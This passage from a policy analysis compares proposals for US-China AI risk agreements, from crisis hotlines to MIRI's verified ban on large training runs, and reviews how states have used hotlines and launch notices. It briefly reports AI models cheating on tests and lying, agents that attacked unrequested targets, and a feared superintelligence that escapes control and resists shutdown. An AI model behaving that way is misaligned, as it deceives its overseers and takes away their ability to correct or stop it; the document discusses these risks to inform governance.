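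Knight and Singer say their plan does not mean slowing innovation. Others who favour starting with talks would go further. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, urged the two governments to use their September session to explore slowing the most advanced AI development. The think tank hoped that defining urgent safety concerns and sharing research would make this easier.

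### Parallel exchange without a bargain

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings in July 2026, agree with Knight and Singer's choice of subjects but recommend less ambitious goals. Under their proposal, technical experts from the two governments would meet often to compare how they test models and reduce risks. They might also promise to contact each other between meetings if something urgent happened. Neither government would adopt a safety measure in exchange for one by the other, an approach that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action.

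Their example is the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. They argue that Biden and Xi negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement but not the policy, because each government already wanted humans in charge for its own reasons. The understanding was self-enforcing in the strict sense that neither country's restraint depended on the other's, so neither had to check the other's compliance.

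MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls, Chinese access to American models and pressure on China's open-source models out of the talks. China releases almost all its models openly and would see such pressure as an attempt to make it less competitive. They also consider two other proposals too ambitious for the next phase. McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks one goal should be safety agreements that place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. Triolo wants the two governments to define red lines for matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the parties should not aim at a treaty "or even shared norms".

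They do accept that red lines and restrictions on releasing models might enter the dialogue "eventually", after confidence-building has restored a minimum of trust. So they belong only loosely with those who would go no further than talks.

A parallel exchange cannot produce safety measures that are worthwhile only if both countries take them. Suppose a country that adds a month of testing loses 10 units from the delay and gains 6 in safety. Its rival also gains 6, because a dangerous model could do harm in either country. Neither government will add the month by itself, since it would lose 10 and gain only 6. If both added it, each would lose 10 and gain 12. They could agree to do this, but each would be tempted to skip its own tests and still benefit from the other's, so the agreement would probably need verification. MacCarthy and Schonander avoid that need by giving up such gains.

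### Why some would sign nothing

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, published *AI Dialogue with China* a week before the May summit. The paper recommends crisis channels, voluntary norms and efforts to reach consensus on military AI. The institute values the Moscow–Washington hotline for keeping enemies in contact during crises, whether or not it helped to produce arms treaties.

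R Street objects to enforceable limits because the United States might keep them while China did not. A partner might openly leave the agreement after the others had planned around it, as R Street says Japan did with the naval limits of the 1920s. A partner might also stay in and cheat secretly, as the Soviet Union did with the ban on biological weapons. R Street thinks an AI agreement would be prone to both. The number of parameters in a model (the values it learns in training) is a poor guide to its abilities, and an outsider could not tell a research programme that obeyed a treaty from one that broke it. Supporters of limits usually propose counting chips or calculations instead, but R Street does not address those proposals.

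R Street also fears that talks will gradually turn into commitments. It objected to Bessent leading the American side because finance officials might negotiate formal frameworks and measurable targets to have something to announce at a summit. This worry looks more reasonable now that Bessent and He Lifeng have led the first session within the trade negotiations, though the September texts contain no targets.

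R Street's recommendation of a consensus on military AI fits poorly with its other recommendations. It expects that such a consensus would not constrain American development. That is true of a loose consensus, but not of the stricter reading of the Shenzhen understanding, under which a person must confirm every strike.

In July, the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank concerned mainly with nuclear deterrence, published a more sweeping objection, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that limits would favour China even if both governments signed the same text, because American courts and agencies would make American companies obey, while the Communist Party could let Chinese companies ignore the rules. They add that China is behind in the most advanced models and in chips, so it would gain if everyone else slowed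 down while it caught up.

They add that AI is a poor fit for treaties that count and cap weapons. The same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. They want Washington to deny China chips, manufacturing tools, cloud access and expertise, and to develop its own AI as fast as possible. They cite estimates that the West's hold on these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. According to a closing note, Claude, an AI model, largely wrote the section containing the inventory argument and the estimates, and the authors edited it. That is a reason to check the estimates before relying on them, though it does not refute the argument.

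Their own evidence also shows that export controls don't fully block access to restricted chips. They mention men charged in Singapore over servers containing such chips, and at least eleven Chinese entities that sought access to them through cloud services. They treat this as a reason for tighter enforcement, but it also means that violations of export controls are hard to detect, as violations of an agreement would be. The United States can at least tighten the controls without Chinese consent.

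Dodge and Hochberg argue against limits but do not discuss hotlines, so it is unclear whether they would accept an incident channel.

### What Beijing has accepted and refused

China's leaders have accepted talks, general principles and the incident channel. In May 2026 Liu Pengyu, spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said China was ready to communicate about reducing AI risks, according to Mint's *US and China pursue guardrails to stop AI rivalry*. China's account of the September summit referred to jointly preventing "the misuse and abuse of AI" and keeping it under human control, as quoted in War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). After Shenzhen, China promised more cooperation on AI. None of these statements commits China to limit its own AI development.

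Even modest principles can take time to negotiate. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons took more than a year, according to *China and America must get serious about AI risk*, an opinion article in Mint. The article describes Chinese officials as inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and says that in this case they also had to consider Russia, which had opposed similar language in international bodies.

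China has domestic reasons to want warning of accidents. Elmgren and Koh note that Xi has singled out "technological loss of control" as a concern, and that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Ruhl reports that Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, has pointed to the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement as a model for managing the rivalry with the United States. Zhou was speaking of the rivalry in general, so his view only indirectly supports an AI agreement. More directly, an essay from Tsinghua CISS, Xiao Qian's centre, recommends that the dialogue begin with a structured discussion of shared risks, such as misuse by non-state groups and malfunctions of advanced systems, before attempting every question of AI governance.

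Chinese officials have been much less welcoming of calls for restraint that would also preserve American advantages. In the essay they dismissed as fearmongering, Amodei called for slower AI development worldwide, but also for the United States to keep its lead and its restrictions on chip sales. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, responded that confrontation and "vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". A day before Guo spoke, Chen Yixin, a senior security official, accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere.

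This fits poorly with Dodge and Hochberg's claim that China strongly prefers arms control for AI. They cite China's 2025 action plan and its proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization, but these concern governance and access to technology more than caps on AI development. Beijing may still favour a limit that applied equally to both countries and came with relief from chip controls, a possibility Amodei's proposal did not test.

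Chinese experts attach conditions to softer forms of cooperation too. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports mutual exchange on incident reporting, model evaluation methods and red-teaming, but she says China would not accept a passive role in a risk assessment system that the United States alone had defined. Her condition is a problem for Knight and Singer's common baseline if most of its methods come from American laboratories, but less of a problem for MacCarthy and Schonander's plan, which lets each country keep its own rules.

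### Where the two groups part

The dispute is narrower than these articles' titles suggest. Nobody in the table below proposes a cap on AI development now or opposes a crisis channel.

| Proposal | Crisis channel | Common standards | Limits on AI later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruhl | Yes, with notice of major training runs | No position | No position |
| Elmgren and Koh | Yes, voluntary | Shared definitions of incidents | Scope may widen; no limit proposed |
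| Knight and Singer | Yes | Yes, for testing and safeguards | No slowing of innovation |
| Brookings | Perhaps, for urgent developments | Not as a goal | Red lines possible once trust returns |
| R Street Institute | Yes | Voluntary norms only | No enforceable limits |
| Dodge and Hochberg | No position | No | No |

Elmgren and Koh would design a channel so that it could grow, while R Street wants negotiators to guard against that. Ruhl's notice of training runs shows how a channel could lead to limits. To decide which runs to announce, the two governments would need a common compute threshold and some idea of who was training what. They could then turn the trigger for a notice into a ceiling with a fairly small change to the text. That makes the notice useful preparation in the eyes of someone who hopes for limits, and gives someone who fears them a reason to refuse it.

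Knight and Singer also disagree with MacCarthy and Schonander about whether one country's safety measures should depend on the other's. Knight and Singer's common baseline would be worth more if each side could count on the other to follow it. MacCarthy and Schonander want each country to do only what it would choose to do anyway.

The opponents of limits also have different reasons, so different events could change their minds. MacCarthy and Schonander want trust to be established first. R Street objects that cheating is hard to detect, an objection that should weaken if someone finds a reliable way to check. Dodge and Hochberg argue that detection would not be enough, pointing out that the other signatories of the Treaty of Versailles knew Germany was violating it but lacked the political will to respond.

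## The case for verified limits on AI development

A hotline is useful when one government might mistake the other's accident for an attack. People who want limits on AI development worry more about an accident that both governments would understand but be unable to stop. If a company built an AI system that could escape human control and resist attempts to shut it down, a call from Washington to Beijing would not stop it. On this view, governments have to act earlier, while companies are still deciding what to build. Acting alone is hard for any government because a company or country that slows down expects its rivals to overtake it.

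### A ban on training more capable models

The most complete proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published in November 2025 and later revised. Under the proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt would last until developers could build such a system safely, which might take decades.

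Scher and colleagues start from the premise that nobody knows how to give an advanced AI the right goals. An automated process sets the hundreds of billions of numbers or more that determine a model's behaviour, and nobody can reliably tell from those numbers why the model made a particular choice. Current models cheat on tests and lie to users despite their developers' efforts to prevent this. Scher and colleagues expect harder versions of these problems in systems too capable for people to correct. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might kill everyone to prevent humans from building a competitor, or as a side effect of something else it was doing.

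Scher and colleagues do not claim that extinction is certain. They argue that even a 10% chance is unacceptable, and that regulators in fields such as nuclear power take strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely. The evidence for 10% is expert opinion, and experts disagree. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task, so most gave a lower chance. But the argument doesn't depend on the 10% figure, because a 2% chance would also be far above what regulators accept elsewhere.

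The agreement would ban any new training run of more than 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic calculations used in training). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the agreement would ban training it again. The American reporting threshold that Trump revoked was a hundred times higher than the threshold for the proposed ban. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. People could go on using existing models, and companies could still develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

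The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council, which could later admit others. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint pause without global enforcement might last a couple of years before somebody else did. The coalition would therefore try to bring in nearly every country and use export controls and sanctions against those that stayed out. If these failed, its members could disrupt a dangerous project by other means. Such disruption could easily start an international crisis, so even this agreement would probably need a hotline.

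### Why the limits extend to chips and research

To enforce a limit on calculations, governments have to know where the chips are. Under the MIRI plan, they would find the existing AI chips, track new ones and bring all but small clusters into monitored sites. Outside those sites, nobody could run a cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip common in AI data centres.

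A small hidden cluster could not easily break the ban. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might use half of that, so sixteen of them would need roughly four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The same cluster would pass 10²² FLOP in about two weeks, so the rule on medium-sized runs would be much easier to break in secret.

The ban would also weaken as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. After four years at that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 1.2 × 10²², and the sixteen chips could train it in under three weeks. A single advance can also speed up this decline. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary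 progress. An approach other than deep learning might need far fewer chips still.

This is why Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think it could work here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could rely on interviews and whistleblowers. It still looks like the hardest part of the plan to enforce, because a new training method is much easier to hide than a data centre.

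Verification is central to the plan because Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips. Voluntary declarations would not be enough, even if they covered nearly every chip. If a country had a million H100s and declared 99% of them, the 10,000 it kept back could reach the 10²⁴ limit in little more than two days at the speed assumed above. The other side would want to find those chips itself, through intelligence work, inspections and monitoring at the declared sites.

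### Slowing down without stopping

Proposals from inside the AI industry in 2026 are much milder. In July, more than a thousand employees of the leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories asked only for the means to slow down, though a CNN report, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026), presents this as a call to slow down now.

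The letter's signatories disagree about whether the means of slowing AI development would be useful. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them. Danny Sawyer of Google also signed, although he thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, because he would rather have a plan than a panicked response to a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI signed without knowing what form the tools should take. The letter is therefore good evidence that many people in the companies want the option of slowing down, but it doesn't show support for any particular limit.

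In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, which the industry calls recursive self-improvement. His second was that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

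His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, to check whether it kept its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allowed. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without making it conditional on the other two.

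The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have given evaluators access, but not to everything an employee would see, partly to protect intellectual property. A company that withholds information from evaluators it has invited would presumably withhold more from inspectors working for a rival government.

Amodei and MIRI disagree about how to use the time. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling AI, but that they can learn a lot from current ones. He believes another year or two could greatly reduce the risk. At MIRI, Scher and colleagues want to stop before companies train a dangerous system, because governments would otherwise also have to control how people used it. They would rather prepare for decades than gamble that alignment,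 the problem of giving AI the right goals, will be easy.

Amodei would start with narrow agreements with China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists a ban on AI help with biological weapons and compulsory tests of powerful models before release, with a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement as a more ambitious possibility. He would keep the chip controls and try to widen the American lead over the next three to five years, which he thinks could make further limits possible later.

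*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that, under Amodei's plan, any agreement would need either strong verification or terms so limited that a breach would not bring an existential military advantage. This makes sense under the cheating model above, because slow or imperfect detection is less dangerous when there is little to gain from cheating. But it means that the agreements easiest to reach without inspection would do little to slow development. Amodei considers a broad limit on the pace of AI much harder, since the incentive to break it could be enormous.

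In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed American legislation that would include a speed limit. A company with a significantly more capable new model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait as an experiment.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, likes the idea but thinks it would gain too little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the longer wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, even if it applied to every improvement from January 2027. The 14-day version would delay it by about two weeks. He also estimates that postponing a large training run by six weeks while research continued would delay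 dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These estimates come from the project's own model and are very uncertain, but they support MIRI's view that a limit on training needs a limit on research as well.

Lifland thinks safety will require many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead would allow. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown through a deal such as MIRI's agreement. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume development as slowly as they could without losing.

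Chris McGuire's position starts from diplomacy with China, where he favours mutual constraints that would be modest for the United States. Even these would go beyond the incident channel, because each country would have to give something up. Beijing would have an obvious reason to object if the heavier constraints fell on China. McGuire later doubted that the relationship could bear much more than the September results, but that is compatible with his proposal, which concerns what an agreement should achieve rather than what the two governments will accept.

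The table runs roughly from the strictest proposal to the mildest.

| Proposal | What it would limit | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, unmonitored chips and research towards superintelligence | As soon as governments are willing, perhaps for decades |
| Lifland | AI research and development, first in the United States and then by international agreement | An American pause now, then negotiations |
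| Amodei | How soon new models can help build their successors, and the use of models that fail safety checks | American rules now; narrow deals with China first and broader ones later |
| McGuire | Some of China's AI development and a little of America's | A goal for the dialogue, though he doubts the two sides will go further now |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nothing yet | Develop the tools now and use them if necessary |

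### Whether a hotline is the wrong place to start

Supporters of limits have little reason to oppose a hotline. Amodei applauded the September channel, and MIRI's own plan includes an early stage of confidence-building. They object to treating the channel as progress on the main danger, since a warning does not make a company under pressure from competitors less likely to build something it cannot control. Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, argued in response to an earlier Amodei essay that survival requires global limits on developing powerful AI, and that limits on deploying it would not be enough. An incident channel comes into use even later than limits on deployment, after something has gone wrong.

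Advocates of verified limits also argue against waiting. If methods improved at the rate MIRI cites, the calculations needed to reach a given ability fell at least ninefold between the Geneva meeting and the next official dialogue. Meanwhile, more chips spread around the world, and governments had more reason to build secret facilities. Another two years spent staffing a channel and defining an incident could make a limit much harder to verify, even if the channel worked perfectly.

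Scher and colleagues thought their agreement would be sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, and they wanted development to stop before AI could automate AI research. Amodei reports that models have started to speed up this research. This suggests that some of the time for an agreement may already have passed, and that a limit on training alone may soon not be enough.

One objection to verified limits is that no government has agreed to limit AI development. Kumari reports that Trump has opposed slowing down on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Beijing dismissed Amodei's September essay. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept a halt. If the United States and China had refused to set up a hotline in September, they would have had no agreement.

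That is a good reason to sign the September agreement, but not to delay preparing for a limit. Engineers could develop ways to monitor chips while diplomats worked out who would answer the hotline, and neither country would have to slow its AI development to do this. Political will might also appear suddenly after a disaster, and governments would then need a draft agreement and tested methods within weeks. That is a practical reason to support what the employees asked for.

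### What the leader would give up

The United States would have the most to lose from an equal limit. Kumari cites a White House report's estimate that the country has 74% of the world's computing power for AI. Under a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP, American companies could still use that computing power to run existing models, but it would no longer help them train better models than China could. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their agreement.

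Amodei accepts part of this objection. He thinks companies in democratic countries can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, because Chinese projects could otherwise move ahead and endanger national security. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger, which would leave more room for caution. A larger lead would make a short American slowdown safer, but it would not protect the United States if China broke the agreement during a halt lasting decades.

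Scher and colleagues answer that being ahead in building something nobody can control does not protect a country. If an American company created a superintelligence with the wrong goals, Americans would die along with everyone else.

If governments believed they could lose control of a system built in breach of a limit, they would have much less reason to cheat. Suppose that keeping the limit is worth 3 to a government, and that breaking it is worth 5 if the resulting system stays under control and −20 if it does not. The government then gains from cheating only if it puts the chance of losing control below 8%. At 5%, the expected value of a breach is 3.75, so it cheats. At 10%, the expected value is only 2.5, so it would keep the limit even if nobody could see a breach.

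A limit on superintelligence would therefore be self-enforcing, in the strict sense, for a government that is frightened enough. But each government would also need to know that the other was just as frightened. Beijing cannot observe what Washington believes about the risk, and a company close to a breakthrough has a strong incentive to tell its government that its system is safe. Verification would guard against a rival that was overconfident about safety as well as one that had planned to cheat from the start.

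The answer also depends on how likely a loss of control is. Amodei believes companies can build powerful AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Someone who shares his confidence and puts the risk at 1% could reasonably be more afraid of China taking the lead. People who agree about China's intentions may therefore disagree about a limit because they disagree about how hard AI is to control.

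Even a government that accepted MIRI's view of the danger would have to consider breakout. The agreement preserves the chips so that people can keep using current AI, but a country that seized back control of its data centres could then resume training quickly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might extend the time needed for breakout to a decade or more. They chose not to require this because the world would also lose the AI it already uses safely.

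## Whether states have kept and used risk-reduction agreements

Supporters and critics of limits on AI development mostly agree that governments keep hotline and notification agreements even without inspection, and the record largely supports this. But a government can keep such an agreement and still get little from it. It can staff a hotline for decades and then ignore it in a crisis, or send a truthful warning that the other side does not believe. So it also matters whether governments used these agreements when something went wrong, and whether the messages changed anyone's mind.

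### Hotline messages in a crisis

The Moscow–Washington hotline was first used seriously in June 1967, when Israel went to war with its Arab neighbours. Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin wrote to President Lyndon Johnson on the first morning, and the two leaders exchanged about twenty messages in six days. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship. Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards it and told Kosygin why. The crews of Soviet vessels following the American fleet could have seen the aircraft take off without knowing the reason. Johnson's message gave Moscow an innocent explanation, which it could check by watching where the aircraft went.

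Moscow did not treat the flight as a threat, although it might have stayed calm even without the message. Leaders can also use a hotline to threaten each other quickly. Two days after the flight, Kosygin used the same line to warn that the Soviet Union might take military action if Israel kept advancing in Syria. Johnson responded by moving the fleet closer to the Syrian coast.

In December 1979, President Jimmy Carter used the hotline to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help. Carter said publicly that this was untrue, because Soviet troops had just killed the leader who had supposedly invited them. Both leaders used the line as intended, but the exchange left Carter trusting Brezhnev less.

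The United States and China have had at least one exchange meant to reassure. Ruhl recounts that in 2020 American defence officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack. General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, reportedly told his counterpart that he would call before any attack. A general planning a surprise attack could say the same, so the promise alone proved little. It may have helped if Chinese officers could see that American forces were not preparing to attack.

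Milley called again around the time of the January 2021 assault on the US Capitol, after intelligence suggested that China feared an American attack. *Modernizing Sino-U.S. Confidence-Building Measures* (Witherspoon, Wichterman and Singh, 2024) mentions that call but describes the two countries' crisis channels as underused.

### Launch notices after the arms treaty ended

The strongest evidence for self-enforcement comes from the 1988 agreement on missile launches. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Miscalculation*, found no reported disruption since it took effect. Each side sends its notices through a permanent nuclear risk reduction centre and states where the missile will take off and come down. For a submarine launch, it need give only the general launch area, so it does not have to reveal the submarine's exact position. A notice stays valid for four days, so a short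 delay does not require a new one.

The launch notices outlasted New START, the 2010 treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped sending the data the treaty required. The United States later withheld much of its own data, but both governments said they would keep announcing launches under the 1988 agreement. New START expired on 5 February 2026. According to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, Russia had offered to keep observing the treaty's main limits informally, and the United States had not replied.

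A month later, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov told the state news agency RIA Novosti that the launch agreement was working. In May the Kremlin said it had warned the United States and other countries before testing its new Sarmat missile, according to the Polish news report *Rosyjskie wojsko przeprowadziło test nowego strategicznego pocisku balistycznego* (Dziennik.pl). The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), updated in November, says Russian officials have reaffirmed their commitment to these notices.

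Most of this evidence consists of Russian officials saying that Russia has complied. The two governments keep compliance information largely confidential, and Alberque and colleagues infer that the notices continued after the treaty expired partly because neither side has accused the other of stopping. This inference is fairly good, though a similar one would be weak for many other agreements. American satellites can detect the heat of a missile launch, so the United States would probably know about an unannounced one, and it has usually been willing to accuse Russia of breaking agreements.

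In November 2024, Russia warned the United States before firing an Oreshnik missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Kremlin said it sent the notice 30 minutes before the launch. The 1988 agreement covers only longer-range missiles, so it probably did not require any notice. Russia was attacking a country that the United States was arming, but it still wanted to keep Washington from mistaking the launch for the start of a nuclear war. The warning did nothing to protect Dnipro, but it shows that governments can have a strong incentive to warn each other even when they have little else in common.

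Governments sometimes decide that giving notice is not enough. In March 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States postponed a Minuteman III missile test, which it later cancelled. It could have announced the launch under the agreement, but it did not want to risk a misunderstanding.

### Notices without an agreement

China has no launch notification agreement with the United States, although it has had one with Russia since 2009. Alberque and colleagues report that China has resisted a formal agreement with the United States because it worries about operational security and intelligence gathering. Even so, China notified the United States and other countries before testing a long-range missile over the Pacific in 2024.

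It gave notice again before a submarine launch on 6 July 2026. The State Department complained that the notice came only a few hours ahead and gave too few details, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches*. Australia, Japan and New Zealand also received notice and were unhappy about the test.

In August, the United States and about forty other countries called for at least 24 hours' notice of such launches. In a statement published by the Latvian Foreign Ministry, they said that regular notices "do not constrain any nation's military development or operational needs". Global Times' *China rejects US-led statement on missile test notification, warns against ‘political manipulation’* (2026) reports that China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, objected to the use of Chinese goodwill for geopolitical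 ends. He treated the July notice as a favour. Without an agreement, a government may still see a reason to send some warning, but it decides how early to send it and how much to say.

According to the Russian news site 360.ru, Russia said the appeal was not aimed at it because it already sends notices, including to the United States, on a reciprocal basis. Russia was referring to the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary code from 2002 that about 150 countries have joined. Russia has made its notices depend on reciprocity before. It began sending them under the code in 2004 but stopped in 2008, complaining that the United States was not complying. The United States began sending its own in 2010 to encourage Russia to resume.

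Russia stopped sending these notices, so its willingness to send them must have depended on what the United States did. It could probably stop safely because the 1988 agreement still covered the launches most likely to alarm Washington. This suggests that a government that already gives notice of the events its rival fears most will use some of its other notices as bargaining chips.

### Ships and aircraft at close quarters

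Warships meet far more often than governments test long-range missiles, so the Incidents at Sea Agreement offers many more chances to see how the parties behave. In the 1960s, Soviet and American crews disrupted each other's exercises, pushed against each other's ships and tried to dazzle officers on the bridge with bright lights. In May 1968, a Soviet bomber crashed while flying low past the American carrier USS *Essex* off Norway. Formal talks began in October 1971 and produced the agreement within eight months.

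Accounts of the agreement commonly put the number of incidents in the late 1960s at more than a hundred a year. Sean Lynn-Jones's *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985) gives about forty potentially dangerous incidents for the year to June 1983. On the face of it, the number fell by about 60%.

However, the two figures may not count the same things. They come mostly from American accounts of what Soviet crews did, and officers can disagree about whether a manoeuvre was dangerous or ordinary surveillance. The agreement also set up a procedure for reporting incidents, so American captains may afterwards have reported cases they would once have ignored, in which case the real improvement was larger than the figures suggest.

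The figures also don't show how often ships met. The Soviet navy was growing during those years, so encounters may have become more common. If their number had doubled, a fall from 100 incidents to 40 would mean the risk in each encounter fell by 80%. The risk would have fallen by less than 60% if encounters had become rarer. The agreement also came out of the same summit as the first limits on missiles, when both governments wanted calmer relations, so some of the change might have come from orders their navies would have received anyway.

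The agreement also remains in force between the United States and Russia, and the two navies held their annual review meeting every year except 1994, 2004 and 2014, according to Alberque and colleagues. They suggest that it survived because the navies negotiated it and run it themselves, which keeps it fairly well protected from political disputes.

The parties have not always obeyed the agreement, though. In April 2016, Russian jets repeatedly flew very low past the American destroyer USS *Donald Cook* in the Baltic, and American officers said the jets were simulating attacks, which the agreement forbids. The parties have also disputed where it applies. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. Moscow said the Americans were in Soviet territorial waters, while the agreement covers the high seas.

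A captain may gain something by harassing a foreign ship, so the rules are not strictly self-enforcing. They seem to work mainly because the other crew sees a breach immediately and can respond the same way the next day. The navies can then argue about the breach at the next review, which is less dangerous than settling it at sea.

### Calls that went unanswered or unmade

People who doubt a new hotline usually cite China's record in crises. The leaders' hotline and the maritime consultation agreement had both existed since 1998 when a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan on 1 April 2001. The Chinese pilot died, and the American aircraft made an emergency landing on the island with 24 people aboard. American diplomats tried to reach Chinese officials but waited about twelve hours for a meeting.

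Similarly, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese spy balloon on 4 February 2023, China's defence ministry refused Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart. The ministry later said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. That August, the Philippines said it could not reach Chinese officials on a maritime hotline for several hours after a Chinese coast guard ship fired water cannon at Philippine boats.

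These silences may have had different causes. In 2001, the officials who received the calls may have had no authority to speak until the leadership decided what had happened. Better procedures could help with that, for example by letting a duty officer confirm receipt and promise an answer by a set time. In 2023, the refusal was deliberate. A government that sees talking as a concession can refuse to talk even when it knows whom to call, so a better telephone system would not have changed the outcome.

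Governments other than China also break off contact to show displeasure, even though they lose some of their own protection by doing so. In June 2017, Russia suspended an arrangement with the United States for avoiding air accidents over Syria, but soon resumed using it. The two countries suspended a high-level military dialogue in 2021 and did not agree to restore it until February 2026, according to the Associated Press (2026). The dialogue was therefore closed for the first four years of the full-scale war in Ukraine, although the two militaries set up a separate line in 2022 to avoid clashes.

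Governments continued to send routine launch notices over the same years. They seem to find it easier to keep exchanging technical notices than to hold political talks, perhaps because nobody treats sending coordinates as a diplomatic favour. If so, an AI incident channel with fixed forms and regular messages would be more likely to stay in use than one that relies on senior officials to call each other.

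India chose not to use its hotlines with Pakistan in March 2022, when it accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile that flew more than 100 km into Pakistani airspace and crashed. The missile carried no warhead, and nobody died. India acknowledged the accident only two days later. The two countries' 2005 agreement requires 72 hours' notice before each ballistic missile test, but it does not cover cruise missiles and could not have required advance notice of an accidental launch.

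This is a hard case for the theory of self-enforcement. Pakistan could see that something had entered its airspace, and a wrong guess could have led to a war between nuclear powers. Both the chance of a dangerous misreading and the possible loss, as used in the reporting condition above, were therefore substantial. India may not have known at first where the missile had landed, or its officers may have been afraid to tell their superiors. Either way, a government needs a quick and honest report from its own armed forces before it can decide whether to warn another country.

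### Accidents that no satellite can see

American officers can tell when Russia launches a missile without notice, but they have no comparable way to detect an accident inside a closed building. If Russia reports no accidents for a year, it may have had none or hidden several.

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. On the morning of 28 April, workers set off radiation alarms at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 km away. Swedish officials asked Moscow for an explanation. The Soviet Union admitted the accident in a brief announcement that evening, only after fallout had made it impossible to hide.

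The Soviet leadership did not have to fear that staying silent would start a war, because no foreign government was likely to mistake a reactor fire for an attack. An early warning would have embarrassed Moscow and mainly helped people in other countries.

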